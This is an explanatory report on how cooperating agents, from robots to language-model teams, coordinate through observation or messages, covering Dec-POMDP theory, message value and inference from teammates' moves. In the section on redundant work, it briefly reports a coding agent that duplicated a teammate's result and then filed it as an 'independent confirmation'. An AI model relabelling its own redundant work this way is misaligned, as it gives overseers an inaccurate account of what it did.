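# Implicit and explicit communication among cooperating AI agents: when observation suffices and when language is needed

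## What does it mean to coordinate by observation or by message?

Agents that work on the same job need to find out what the others have done and what they will do next. They can observe a teammate's movements or the state in which it left the work, or they can send each other messages. Roboticists call the first implicit communication and the second explicit communication, and by the 1990s they were building teams of both kinds. The same choice now arises for software agents built on large language models. These agents can write to one another in plain English at any time, but every word takes computation to write and to read. How much of this messaging could observation replace?

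### The agents and the task

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing between requests. An agent is such a model placed in a loop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) breaks one turn of the loop into steps in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons about both, makes a plan, picks an action, executes it with a tool and stores the result. The action might be a step in a simulated building, an edit to a file or a message. A teammate's actions can affect the agent only if they appear in its input or memory, and "seeing" a teammate means only that they do.

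The definition of a cooperative task is less settled. *Cooperative Mobile Robotics*, a survey by Cao, Fukunaga and colleagues, includes one definition that requires a common interest or reward, another that requires interaction "usually based on communication", and a third that requires a gain such as time saved. The second partly assumes an answer to this report's question by including communication in the definition. The first is more useful here. It means that the agents share a goal and that success is judged by the team's result.

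In the example used from here on, agents A and B must carry boxes from eight rooms along a corridor to a store at one end. Each sees only the room or stretch of corridor it is in, a limitation known as partial observability. Roboticists call this kind of job foraging. Cao and colleagues explain that it makes a good test because each robot could do the whole job alone, so the only question is whether several do better. Adding B helps if A and B mostly end up in different rooms.

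### Three ways to inform without a message

The simplest way to coordinate is for B to watch A. B steps into the corridor, sees A turn into the kitchen, and goes to the study instead. Parker (2008), in *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems*, calls this passive action recognition. It doesn't rely on a communication channel that could fail or become overloaded, but it works only as far as B can see A and interpret A's actions. B could misinterpret the turn into the kitchen, for example, if A is only passing through on the way to another room.

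B can also learn from what A leaves behind, as when it enters the study after A has gone and finds the shelves bare. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, a term from research on social insects. It works even when A is out of sight or no longer running. According to Parker, it is limited by how well the perceivable world reflects the facts that matter to the job. B has to walk to the study to see the shelves, and once there it can't tell whether A emptied them or they never held a box, or where A went next.

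The remaining way is for A to choose its actions partly for B's benefit. Suppose A is heading for the library, whose door is next to the music room's. A can cross early to the library's side of the corridor, which makes its path slightly longer but its destination obvious sooner. Roboticists call this legibility. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested it with a leader that knew the order in which a pair had to collect six items and a follower that had to infer the order from the leader's movements. Both agents were needed to lift each item, and they could not send messages. The experiment compared a leader using the best policy for the task itself with one using a policy trained to favour actions that set the true target apart from the alternatives.

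With the clearer leader, the follower identified the next item half a step to a full step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones. The pair finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes; on the smallest, the difference was 38 steps against 39. In a second task, where the targets ran away, the clear leader saved steps on the 10-by-10 grid (about 90 against 113) but not on the two bigger grids, possibly because a leader that heads straight for its target gives the others less time to cluster. These agents were small trained policies, not language models, but the trade-off applies to implicit signals in general. Wittner (2026) argues in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an action that has to do the job and carry information may do the job worse, and that the receiver still has to work out whether it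 was a signal.

Agents can also learn this habit from scratch. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) gave each agent an extra reward for actions that helped its partner infer information only that agent had.

### Where a message begins

A can instead send the message "Kitchen and study are empty, taking the library next." From it, B can learn where A has already looked, what A found in rooms B has not visited, and where A plans to go next. The message helps only if it arrives, B reads it, and it is true.

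The two kinds are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. A common definition calls communication implicit when an agent's behaviour carries information that the agent did not deliberately convey. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, object that judging intent requires ascribing human-like mental states to software. They base the distinction on agents' inputs and outputs instead. If A's input contains only the other agents' positions, whatever A learns from B is implicit. If it also contains a symbol that B emitted in addition to moving, that symbol is explicit communication.

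From here on, this report uses a similar test: an act is implicit if it has any purpose besides informing, asking or committing. Purpose here means the act's function in the task, so the test doesn't require guessing at mental states. One can ask whether the act would still be worth doing if there were no teammates. Carrying a box would be, but sending the sentence about the kitchen would not. A would have no reason to take the detour along the library's side if it were alone, but the detour still counts as implicit because it gets A to the library.

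By this test, software agents can leave both traces and messages in the same medium. When an agent saves a change to shared code, the change is a trace because the program needs it. The note attached to the change is a message because the program would run identically without it. (A programmer working alone also writes such notes, as reminders to themselves.) Similarly, a paragraph in a shared draft is work, while a line at the top saying who is writing which part is a message, though teammates get it only if they open the file. A claim marker, a fixed-format tag such as "library: A", counts as a message because it exists only to inform and commit. But it stays in the environment like a trace and can convey only one thing, and if the software enforces it by locking the library door, it does more than inform. Claims are therefore best treated as a halfway case.

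The test fails when an action does work and also carries an agreed code. Suppose A and B agree that a box set down on the left of the store means "upper rooms next". Setting the box down is part of the work, but the choice of left serves only as code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) build a method on such coded actions in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* and call it implicit. Grupen and colleagues class communication through actions and gestures as explicit but non-verbal. Neither usage is wrong, so a reader comparing results across papers has to check which acts each study calls implicit and which it calls explicit.

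### Counting what goes wrong

Redundant work is effort spent on something a teammate has done or is doing, when the repetition isn't meant to be useful. The simplest measure counts finished tasks. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) divides the number of repeat completions by the total number of completions. If A and B finish ten searches across eight rooms, two are repeats, so the rate is 2/10, or 0.2. If B abandons a search halfway after noticing the bare shelves, that search isn't counted. Sarkar acknowledges that the measure misses such partial overlap.

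*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), which sends agents through rooms to assist victims, counts how often an agent returns to a room it has already visited and how many steps pass with two or more agents in one room. Neither count captures the most common waste in the box example, where B searches the kitchen ten minutes after A cleared it, because B has never been there before and A has left. For written work, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a rubric to score the task plan and the agents' outputs from 1 to 10, with up to 3 for distinct contributions and 8 or more for near copies. This rubric catches partial overlap but depends on a grader's judgement.

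The clause about intended benefit is needed because some repetition is deliberate. B may recount the boxes to check A's total, and Parker lists robustness through redundancy among the ordinary reasons for using several robots. Whether repeated work is redundant depends on what was planned, however, not on a justification given afterwards. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents improving the same software library. One submitted a change that scored 8.74, a new best. Two minutes later the other submitted its own version of the change, with the same score, and afterwards filed it as an independent confirmation. Nobody had planned a confirmation, so the second submission was redundant work.

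A conflict, by contrast, occurs when two pieces of work cannot both stand, as when A stacks the store by size and B restacks it by colour. Researchers usually measure conflict by counting overwrites or simultaneous edits. It is useful to distinguish conflict from redundancy because the two can change independently. In Sarkar's simulation of 32 simple scripted agents, letting an agent reserve a task while working on it cut conflicting edits from 410 to 138, but the duplicate rate fell only from 0.78 to 0.64. Usage of this term varies too. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) counts both duplicated effort and overwrites as conflicts. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) counted 8,511 conflicts, and 98% were goal conflicts, in which agents had picked the same goal, which this report would describe as redundant work about to happen.

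Idle time includes every round in which an agent doesn't move the job forward, even if the agent is active. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a run in which 45% of the replies yielded no productivity gain; agents with nothing to do announced that they were idle or congratulated a teammate on finishing a task. Total completion time reflects all three problems together, so it is a good summary measure but a poor way to tell which problem caused a delay.

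### Four conditions, and what two of them can show

Agents may or may not be able to perceive each other or each other's work, and they may or may not be able to send messages, which gives four conditions. The step counts below are invented to show how the comparison works in the box example.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot see teammate or its work** | Neither channel: 40 steps | Messages-only: 26 steps |
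| **Can see teammate or its work** | Observation-only: 28 steps | Both: 25 steps |

Messages save 14 steps for agents that cannot see each other and 3 for agents that can. A study with only the top row would correctly report a saving of 14 steps, but a reader who applied that figure to agents that can see each other would overestimate the benefit of messages nearly fivefold. A study with only the bottom row might dismiss messages, even though they help a great deal when agents cannot see each other. The two channels could also reinforce each other. For example, "take the one with red tape" helps only if B can see the tape. Two cells are not enough to show whether observation makes messages less useful or more useful.

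Much research compares only two conditions. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) compares agents with and without access to a shared message board. This measures what the board adds to what the agents could already see, but not what watching one another's work would have achieved. Both conditions in the legibility experiment by Faria and colleagues rely on observation alone, so the experiment shows that clear movement works better than unclear movement, but not how either compares with a leader that names the next item. Balch and Arkin's *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems* (1994) had a richer design, with three types of communication across three robot tasks.

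The cell with neither channel also needs checking, because conditions labelled "no communication" are often observation-only. If A and B share a building, cutting their radio does not isolate them, because B still finds bare shelves. Isolating them requires giving each agent a separate copy of the building or, in a software project, of the files.

### Sending is not the same as being heeded

A message can carry information without changing what the receiver does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Agent A is signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and agent B is listening if it would have acted differently without the message. If A always says "library" before going to the library, but B would have gone to the attic regardless, then A is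 signalling and B is not listening.

In their experiment, messages predicted the sender's actions but rarely affected the receiver's. Two small neural networks played one-round games in which both saw the payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted. With payoffs redrawn at random each round, the symbols came to predict the sender's next action; the statistical link, measured as mutual information, was about 0.20 in the smallest games. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the link between what an agent sent and what it did stayed at about 0.20, even though the messages could no longer be useful. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The link was mostly a by-product of using one network to produce both actions and symbols, and it nearly vanished when the researchers separated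 the two.

The receivers lost little by ignoring the symbols. Dropping the message barely hurt a prediction of the partner's move, because the visible payoffs already revealed most of it. The rates will not carry over to language models, since the players' interests partly diverged and the networks were tiny, but the distinction still applies. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides the problem further for such agents into three questions: whether the message format can hold the needed information, whether the sender picks the right evidence, and whether the recipient uses it correctly.

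It also affects how to read an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. Lowe and colleagues warn that a trained network may fail when its messages are removed simply because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages carried no information. A better check is to change a message's content and watch the receiver, for example by telling B "attic" instead of "library" and seeing whether it turns around.

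Similarly, "observation-only" describes what agents could perceive, and whether they looked must be measured separately. The two coding agents in *Stateless Language Agents* shared a log of every attempt. The one that duplicated the 8.74 result had read the log at the start of its session, before its teammate submitted, and did not check again.

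## When is observation enough in principle?

Long before language models existed, decision theorists studied what a team gains by sharing information. Their models leave out a lot, such as the possibility that an agent misreads a message, but they give exact conditions under which messages add nothing and a rule for when a message is worth sending.

### A model of a team with separate views

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined it for a team whose members share one reward but may see different things. For two agents it has these parts:

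- S is the set of states the world can be in. In the box example, a state gives the positions of A and B and the contents of all eight rooms.
- A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to each agent, such as entering a room or lifting a box.
- Pr(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂. It depends only on the current state and actions, which is what "Markov" means.
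- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward, which goes to the team as a whole.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of things each agent can observe, and O gives the probability of each pair of observations.
- H is the number of steps before the job ends.

An agent's policy, δ, maps everything the agent has observed so far to its next action. The team wants the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward:

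V(δ₁, δ₂) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(H−1)]

Coordination is difficult because each agent's policy can use only that agent's own observations, while the reward depends on both agents' actions.

This list includes no messages, but the agents can still inform each other, because O can make B's observations depend on what A does. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, call this indirect communication. Depending on O, the model can describe a team that communicates only through observation or one that cannot communicate at all.

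To allow messages, Goldman and Zilberstein add a set of symbols, Σ, and a cost for sending each one. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, had built a similar extension, in which a message changes only what teammates believe. Separating messages from actions is partly a choice of notation. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that, in a common special case, one can rewrite a model of a team that sends messages as a model of a team that only acts and observes. The rewritten model has one extra bit in its state, which marks whether the agents are in an acting phase or a communication phase.

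### When every agent sees everything

Suppose agents A and B can both see every room, every box and each other at all times. A can work out the best pair of next actions, one for itself and one for B. B can do the same calculation from the same state and get the same answer, and each then carries out its own action. If A sends "I'm taking the kitchen", B learns nothing, because B has already computed that A would.

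*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) models a team of cooperating agents as players in a game who share one utility function. Pynadath and Tambe show that when each agent can see the full state, messages make no difference to how well the team can do. Their argument also covers what the agents know about each other. Every agent knows the model, including who can see what, so when agent A puts the last box in the store, agent B sees it, A knows that B sees it, B knows that A knows, and so on. The team therefore comes to share the belief that the job is over without anyone announcing it.

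The argument works only if the calculation has a single answer. Suppose the kitchen and the study are equally close and equally full. Then there are two best plans, one where A takes the kitchen and B the study, and one where they swap. If A follows one plan and B follows the other, they end up in the same room, even though both plans are optimal. If each picks a plan by tossing a coin, this happens half the time. Seeing the full state doesn't prevent it, because neither agent's choice is part of the state until that agent has moved.

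A convention solves this. For example, the agents could number themselves and the rooms in advance, and agree that in a tie the lower-numbered agent takes the lower-numbered room. Boutilier discusses conventions that a designer imposes and ones that agents learn. Either way, all the agents have to follow the same rule, and the rule has to break ties. "Take the nearest room" would not be enough, since two agents setting off from the store have the same nearest room.

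How much does a team lose without a convention? Suppose k agents each pick one of n equal jobs at random, independently of one another. Any one agent misses a given job with probability 1 − 1/n, so all k agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^k. The expected number of different jobs that someone picks is therefore

n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^k).

If ten agents each choose one of ten jobs at random, they cover about 6.5 jobs on average, whereas a convention that gives each agent a different job would cover all ten. Two agents choosing among eight rooms clash only one time in eight, so random choice is a reasonable fallback when jobs far outnumber agents. These figures assume that agents choose independently, which may not hold for copies of one language model because they tend to choose alike. In the extreme case, ten identical agents that follow the same fixed rule from the same starting point all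 pick the same job.

An unresolved tie also makes it hard to plan further ahead, as Boutilier discusses in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. Suppose the upper floor has two equally good rooms, worth 10 to the team if the agents split up and nothing if they clash, while the lower floor offers a guaranteed 7. Going upstairs is worth 10 to a team with a convention and 5 to a team that tosses coins, so the agents can't tell which floor is better until they know how they will break the tie. Boutilier's solution includes the state of the coordination mechanism in the state that the agents plan over.

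### When views differ

A convention can also fail when everyone follows it correctly, if the agents have different information. Suppose A and B have agreed to go down a list of rooms, with A taking the first that still has boxes and B the second. The list is kitchen, study, library. A has found the kitchen empty, so it goes to the study. B hasn't been to the kitchen and assumes it still has boxes. B therefore expects A to go there and goes to the study too.

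Even if A and B together know everything relevant, each may still lack information it needs. Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate this with two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each observes only its own coordinates. Their two observations together determine the full state, a property known as joint observability, but neither robot can tell where the other is.

Agents with separate views can sometimes infer what they can't see. If some grid squares can hold only one robot, a robot standing on such a square knows that its teammate is elsewhere. Agents can also agree beforehand to act on something they can both observe. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, the robots agree to meet at one site if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. They can then use the weather, which neither controls, to coordinate without seeing or messaging each other.

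Some jobs need neither observation nor language once the agents have a plan. When there is a single meeting point, every move carries the same penalty and neither robot's movements affect the other's, the best joint policy is for each robot to take its own shortest route. A and B could also agree at the start that A clears rooms one to four and B clears five to eight. They would never search the same room, but they would lose the ability to adjust. If A's four rooms were empty, A would stand idle while B carried every box.

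### How hard it is to find the best plan

Finding the best joint policy can be extremely hard, although the agents discussed so far either already had it or could compute it easily. The difficulty depends on what the agents can observe and whether they can send messages without penalty.

Computer scientists classify such problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Here the question is whether any joint policy earns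 an expected reward of at least K. In Pynadath and Tambe's results below, each entry names the class for which the problem is complete.

| What the agents can see | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their views together reveal the full state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Their views together leave part of the state hidden | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
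| No agent sees anything | NP | NP | NP |

A message can help only when one agent knows something that another doesn't, so messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows. In the top row the agents have nothing left to tell each other, and in the bottom row they are all equally ignorant.

Bernstein and colleagues proved the NEXP results in the "no messages" column. They showed that the problem is this hard with only two agents, even if their combined observations reveal the full state. Since P and NEXP are known to be different, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. With a single agent, the problem is P-complete if the agent sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it doesn't.

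The number of possible policies gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and receives one of two possible observations between each decision and the next. Across those decisions, it could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different observation histories. If it has two actions to choose from each time, it has 2^1023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits. The designer also cannot choose the best action for each history separately, because A's best action depends on what B will do, and B will act on a history that A cannot see.

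This problem disappears when agents can send messages without penalty. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no policy then beats one in which every agent reports everything it observes, because an agent can always ignore extra information and act as it would have without it. When every agent reports everything, planning for the team is only as hard as planning for a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions.

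Costly messages don't help in the table's middle column because these are worst-case results. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that in the worst case messages are too expensive to use, which leaves the agents with the silent problem. Costly messages may still be useful in other cases, but a designer can't count on them to make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein also find that the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, with or without costly messages, if the agents' combined views reveal the full state and neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes.

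The table also doesn't show how well teams perform. Switching off every sensor moves a team from NEXP to NP, but as Pynadath and Tambe point out, one would expect the blind team to earn less reward. "Polynomial" can also be misleading, because it means polynomial in the number of states, which can be very large. If the corridor counts as one place and each room either has boxes or doesn't, the box example has 10 × 10 × 2⁸ = 25,600 states. With four agents and forty rooms, it has more than 10¹⁸.

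### What a message is worth

Sending a message usually has a downside, so an agent has to decide which messages to send. *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2003) treats sending a message as a choice like any other action, with a penalty that could reflect bandwidth or the risk of revealing something to a competitor. The value of a message is then the expected improvement in the team's result minus that penalty.

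Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, write this as a formula. Suppose A knows its own situation, s_A, and has a probability for each situation s_B that B might be in. If either agent starts an exchange, both share what they know, at a total cost of C. The value of communicating now is

VoC = Σ Pr(s_B) × [V*(s_A, s_B) − C − V(s_A, s_B)],

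where the sum runs over B's possible situations. V is the expected result if both agents carry on with their current plans, and V* is the expected result if they share their information and make a new plan. A should start the exchange if the sum is positive.

In their example, two rovers collect rock samples and earn a bonus of 10 if the samples match. Rover 1's site is equally likely to hold either of two rock types. Rover 2 plans to visit a site with the first type but could switch to one with the second. If rover 1 finds the second type, reporting it raises the team's earnings from 2 to 12, so the report is worth 10 − C. If rover 1 finds the first type, rover 2 is already heading to a matching site, so a report is worth −C.

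The same formula gives the wrong answer when rover 2 applies it. Rover 2 doesn't know what rover 1 has found, so it values asking at 0.5 × 10 − C, or 5 − C, and asks whenever C is below 5. But rover 1 would have reported the second type anyway, so rover 2 could wait and take silence to mean the first type. That gets the same result for half the expected cost. Becker and colleagues compare this to a couple cooking dinner, where one partner doesn't keep phoning the other at the shop because the other would call if there were a problem. Silence is informative only if both agents know the rule and messages are reliable. If rover 1's radio is broken, rover 2 will take its silence to mean the first type even when rover 1 has found the second.

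Goldman and Zilberstein prove that agents need send nothing more than their own observations when those observations together reveal the full state and every message reduces the reward by the same amount. Reporting "kitchen empty" is then as good as any instruction or promise. Like the full-observability argument, this result assumes that both agents can work out the best plan from the facts. It also fails when some messages reduce the reward less than others, since a robot might do just as well to send one coordinate instead of two.

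Pynadath and Tambe tested several rules for when to speak in a small simulation of two helicopters. An escort flies ahead and destroys an enemy radar whose position neither helicopter knows in advance. A transport flies low and slowly until it learns that the radar is gone. The escort can send an "all clear" for a penalty, but the transport may also observe the radar's destruction directly. They varied both the message penalty and how well the transport could see, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured how much reward each rule lost compared with a policy that calculates exactly whether sending the message is worthwhile when the escort destroys the radar.

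Always sending the message lost 0.161 on average and never sending it lost 0.160, so neither was better overall. Always sending did worst, with a loss of 1.000, when the message cost was high and the transport could see well. Never sending did worst, with a loss of 0.700, when the cost was low and the transport could see little. STEAM, a teamwork program, sends a message if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that the agents will fail to coordinate without it, C_mt is the cost of that failure and C_c is the cost of the message. This rule lost only 0.063 or 0.083 on average, depending on the value chosen for C_mt. Most of that loss came from using one fixed estimate for every situation. For example, a high-cost message can be worth sending if the transport has a long way to go, but not if it has almost arrived.

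An exhaustive search found a slightly better policy, in which the escort uses observation to decide whether to speak. When the transport can see well, the escort waits one step after destroying the radar and checks how far the transport has moved. The escort sends the message only if the transport is still moving slowly, since it must then have missed the event. The extra gain was small (0.011 on average and 0.120 at most), and the search took over 150 minutes, compared with less than 5 seconds for the simpler policy.

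### A worked example

The STEAM rule can be applied to redundant work with a few changes. Suppose A and B each choose a job that takes T minutes, and there is a chance p that they choose the same one. They notice the clash after d minutes. By then one of them has wasted d minutes, or the whole T minutes if the job ends before they notice. The expected loss is p × min(d, T). Let c be the cost of a message that would have prevented the clash, counting the time to write it and the time to read it. The message pays if

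p × min(d, T) > c.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let T be 30 minutes and c be 1 agent-minute (one minute of one agent's time). The table shows the expected loss in agent-minutes without a message.

| Chance of a clash | Clash never noticed | Clash noticed after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| p = 0.6 | 18 | 1.2 |

The message is worth sending when the clash probability p is above 1 in 30 if the agents can't see each other's work, or above 1 in 2 if they see it after two minutes. Two agents choosing at random among ten jobs face p = 0.1, so the message is worth sending if clashes would go unnoticed, but not if the agents would notice within two minutes. At p = 0.6 it is worth sending in both cases, though only just if they notice early. Observation can lower p if an agent sees its teammate before choosing, and d if it sees the teammate afterwards.

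The rule assumes that the message always prevents the clash. If it works only with probability q, because B may not read it in time or may ignore it, the left side becomes q × p × min(d, T). With p = 0.6 and clashes noticed after two minutes, q must exceed about 0.83 for the message to be worth sending.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one agent moves to another job once they notice the clash, and that moving takes no time. If moving takes 10 minutes, perhaps because the agent has to read a new set of files, each noticed clash wastes 12 minutes instead of 2. The expected loss at p = 0.1 then rises from 0.2 to 1.2 minutes, which makes the message worth sending. Even if moving takes no time, checking on a teammate does. If a check takes more than 0.8 minutes, then at p = 0.1 sending the message loses less time on average than checking. The loss is capped at T only for redundant work.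 In a conflict, one agent may ruin what the other has done, and repairing it can take longer than the original job.

The assumption that exactly one agent moves is probably the least safe. If each leaves the job to the other, both have wasted d minutes, nobody is doing the job, and they may clash again at the next one. If each expects the other to leave, both stay and the loss grows to the full T minutes. A convention about who gives way would fix this, and so would a message sent only after they notice the clash. At p = 0.1, sending that message brings the expected time lost to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 agent-minutes, compared with 1 for always sending a message first. At p = 0.6, the expected loss rises to 1.8 agent-minutes, so it is better to send a message first.

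## How can an agent tell from behaviour what a teammate will do?

Observation prevents a clash only if an agent can use what it sees to predict what its teammate will do. When A turns in the corridor, B has to infer where A is going and decide whether it is sure enough to act.

### Inferring who is doing what

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed a method called Bayesian Delegation for agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. Every agent sees the whole kitchen, including its teammates, but the agents can't send messages and don't know each other's plans. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation, meaning a full list of who is doing which job. Two agents and two jobs give four allocations: two in which the agents split the jobs and two in which they work on the same one. The method then has three steps:

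1. **Prior.** Allocations that the team could finish sooner start with a higher probability. An allocation gets zero if it includes a job nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped.
2. **Update.** After each move, the agent multiplies the probability of each allocation by how likely everyone's moves would be if that allocation were the true one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
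3. **Choice.** The agent picks the most probable allocation, reads off its own job and plans its next move.

The update assumes that agents usually, but not always, move efficiently towards their goals:

P(move | job) ∝ exp(β × Q(move, job))

Q is the expected value of the move for finishing the job, so a move that leads to a longer route has a lower Q. β sets how efficient the observer expects its teammates to be. At β = 0 the observer treats their moves as random and learns nothing from them, while at a very high β it can tell from a single move what a teammate is doing. Wang and colleagues used β = 1.3, fitted to human judgements.

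As a numerical example of an update, suppose only the kitchen and the study still hold boxes, and A and B can see the whole corridor. A is 4 steps from the kitchen and 2 from the study, in opposite directions. B is 4 steps from each. For simplicity, we ignore allocations that send both to the same room. To get an allocation's prior weight, we divide 1 by the number of steps for each job and add the results. This slightly favours sending A to the study.

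A then takes a step towards the kitchen. If the kitchen is its goal, A would get there in 4 steps in total by stepping towards it, 5 by standing still first and 6 by stepping away first. With β = 1.3, these moves have probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. If A's goal is the study, the step it took was the worst of the three, with a probability of 0.06. B stands still, which is equally likely under both allocations, so its move cancels out.

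| | A kitchen, B study | A study, B kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 |
| Prior probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of A's step | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| Prior × chance | 0.297 | 0.033 |
| Updated probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |

One step by A has reversed B's expectation, so B heads for the study. B would have learned nothing if A had stood still. With β = 0.3, A's step would have raised the probability of the kitchen allocation only to 0.55.

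Each agent also updates its beliefs as an outside observer would, ignoring its own previous private intentions. A and B therefore use the same evidence and tend to reach the same conclusion. This can also break a tie without a convention, since the first move by either agent shifts both agents' beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can still differ slightly because each agent's planner estimates Q with some randomness.

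### Results from the cooking game

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three recipes in three kitchens, stopping each run after 100 steps. They compared it with versions missing one of its parts and with a greedy agent that takes whichever job it can finish fastest.

| Method | Favours quick allocations at the start | Learns from moves | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
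| Bayesian Delegation | Yes | Yes | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | Yes | No | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | No | Yes | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | No | No | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, most of the benefit came from the prior. Removing it added about 15 steps, while removing the updates from watching the teammate added only about 2. These updates mattered more with three agents, where they saved about 7 steps. The gap between the full method and the greedy agent overstates the value of inference, because the greedy agent also can't plan to share a job. For example, in one kitchen a counter separates the two agents, and they have to pass food across it to finish.

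All of these agents could see everything and none could send a message, so the experiment compares ways of using observation and doesn't show how a team that talks would have done. The method needs a complete list of jobs and a good estimate of how long each would take. These are available in a kitchen with a fixed recipe, but often not in an open-ended software project.

Some moves are ambiguous no matter how good the method is. In one scene, an agent carries a tomato to the counter. It might be about to plate the tomato, or it might be freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. The method needed a few more moves to tell which.

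### When to act on a guess

Bayesian Delegation always acts on the most probable allocation, even if the probabilities are only 0.60 and 0.40. *Deciding When to Commit To Action During Observation-based Coordination* (Huber and Durfee, 1995) had already studied whether an agent should wait until it is more certain. In the paper's simulation, one agent walked straight to one of several destinations on a 32-by-32 grid. An observer initially considered each destination equally likely, updated its beliefs after every move, and set off only when its belief in one destination passed a threshold.

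The best threshold depended on how much a wrong guess set the observer back. When the observer had to meet the other agent and the destinations were spread evenly, waiting for certainty saved about two moves but took six more time steps. When the destinations were close together, waiting saved almost no moves and added nearly eight time steps, because the observer could have set off towards the whole group immediately. In a layout designed so that a wrong guess sent the observer the opposite way, waiting saved about twenty moves and also finished the task sooner.

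Thresholds below 0.3 made little difference in any layout, and the savings in movement generally began at around 0.5 to 0.7. In the corridor example, B's opening belief of 0.60 falls in that range, so whether B should set off depends on how much extra movement turning back would take. B's updated belief of 0.90 is well above that range.

In these experiments, the observed agent did not watch its observer. If A and B each wait for the other to reveal its plan, neither moves or learns anything, so a team that uses thresholds needs a rule about who goes first. The observer also assumed that its teammate would move in a straight line, so a detour around an obstacle would mislead it. Huber and Durfee thought that agents that can send messages safely and with little effort should probably do so.

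### Actions that carry a code

Besides moving legibly, a teammate can choose actions whose meaning depends on a shared convention. The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of this. Players cooperate to build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number. If someone plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life.

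Suppose the red pile has reached 4, and A points out a single red card in B's hand. The deck has ten red cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Four of them are on the pile. If B has seen none of the other six, the chance that its card is the 5 is 1 in 6, and playing any other red card would lose the team a life. But if both players follow the Good Touch Principle, a convention that players hint only at cards the team will eventually play, the card must be the 5, because the other five are now useless. B can therefore play it safely. The hint is an explicit message that contains only a colour, and B infers the number from A's choice to give it.

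This fails if only one player follows the convention. A might instead have meant that the red card was useless and B should discard it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found this mismatch when language models played a smaller version of Hanabi without first agreeing on conventions (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, 2026). A common cause of failure was that the player receiving the hint assumed the Good Touch Principle and the player giving it did not.

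As Wittner describes, an action can be ambiguous when it has to both serve a practical purpose and send a signal. Suppose A and B agree that A will shut the door of every room it has cleared, but A sometimes also shuts a door to get a wide box past it. If half the rooms are clear and A has shut the doors of one in five of the others, the room behind a shut door is clear with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83. A could make the signal fully reliable by shutting doors only to mark cleared rooms, but it would then have to find a slower way to get the box past.

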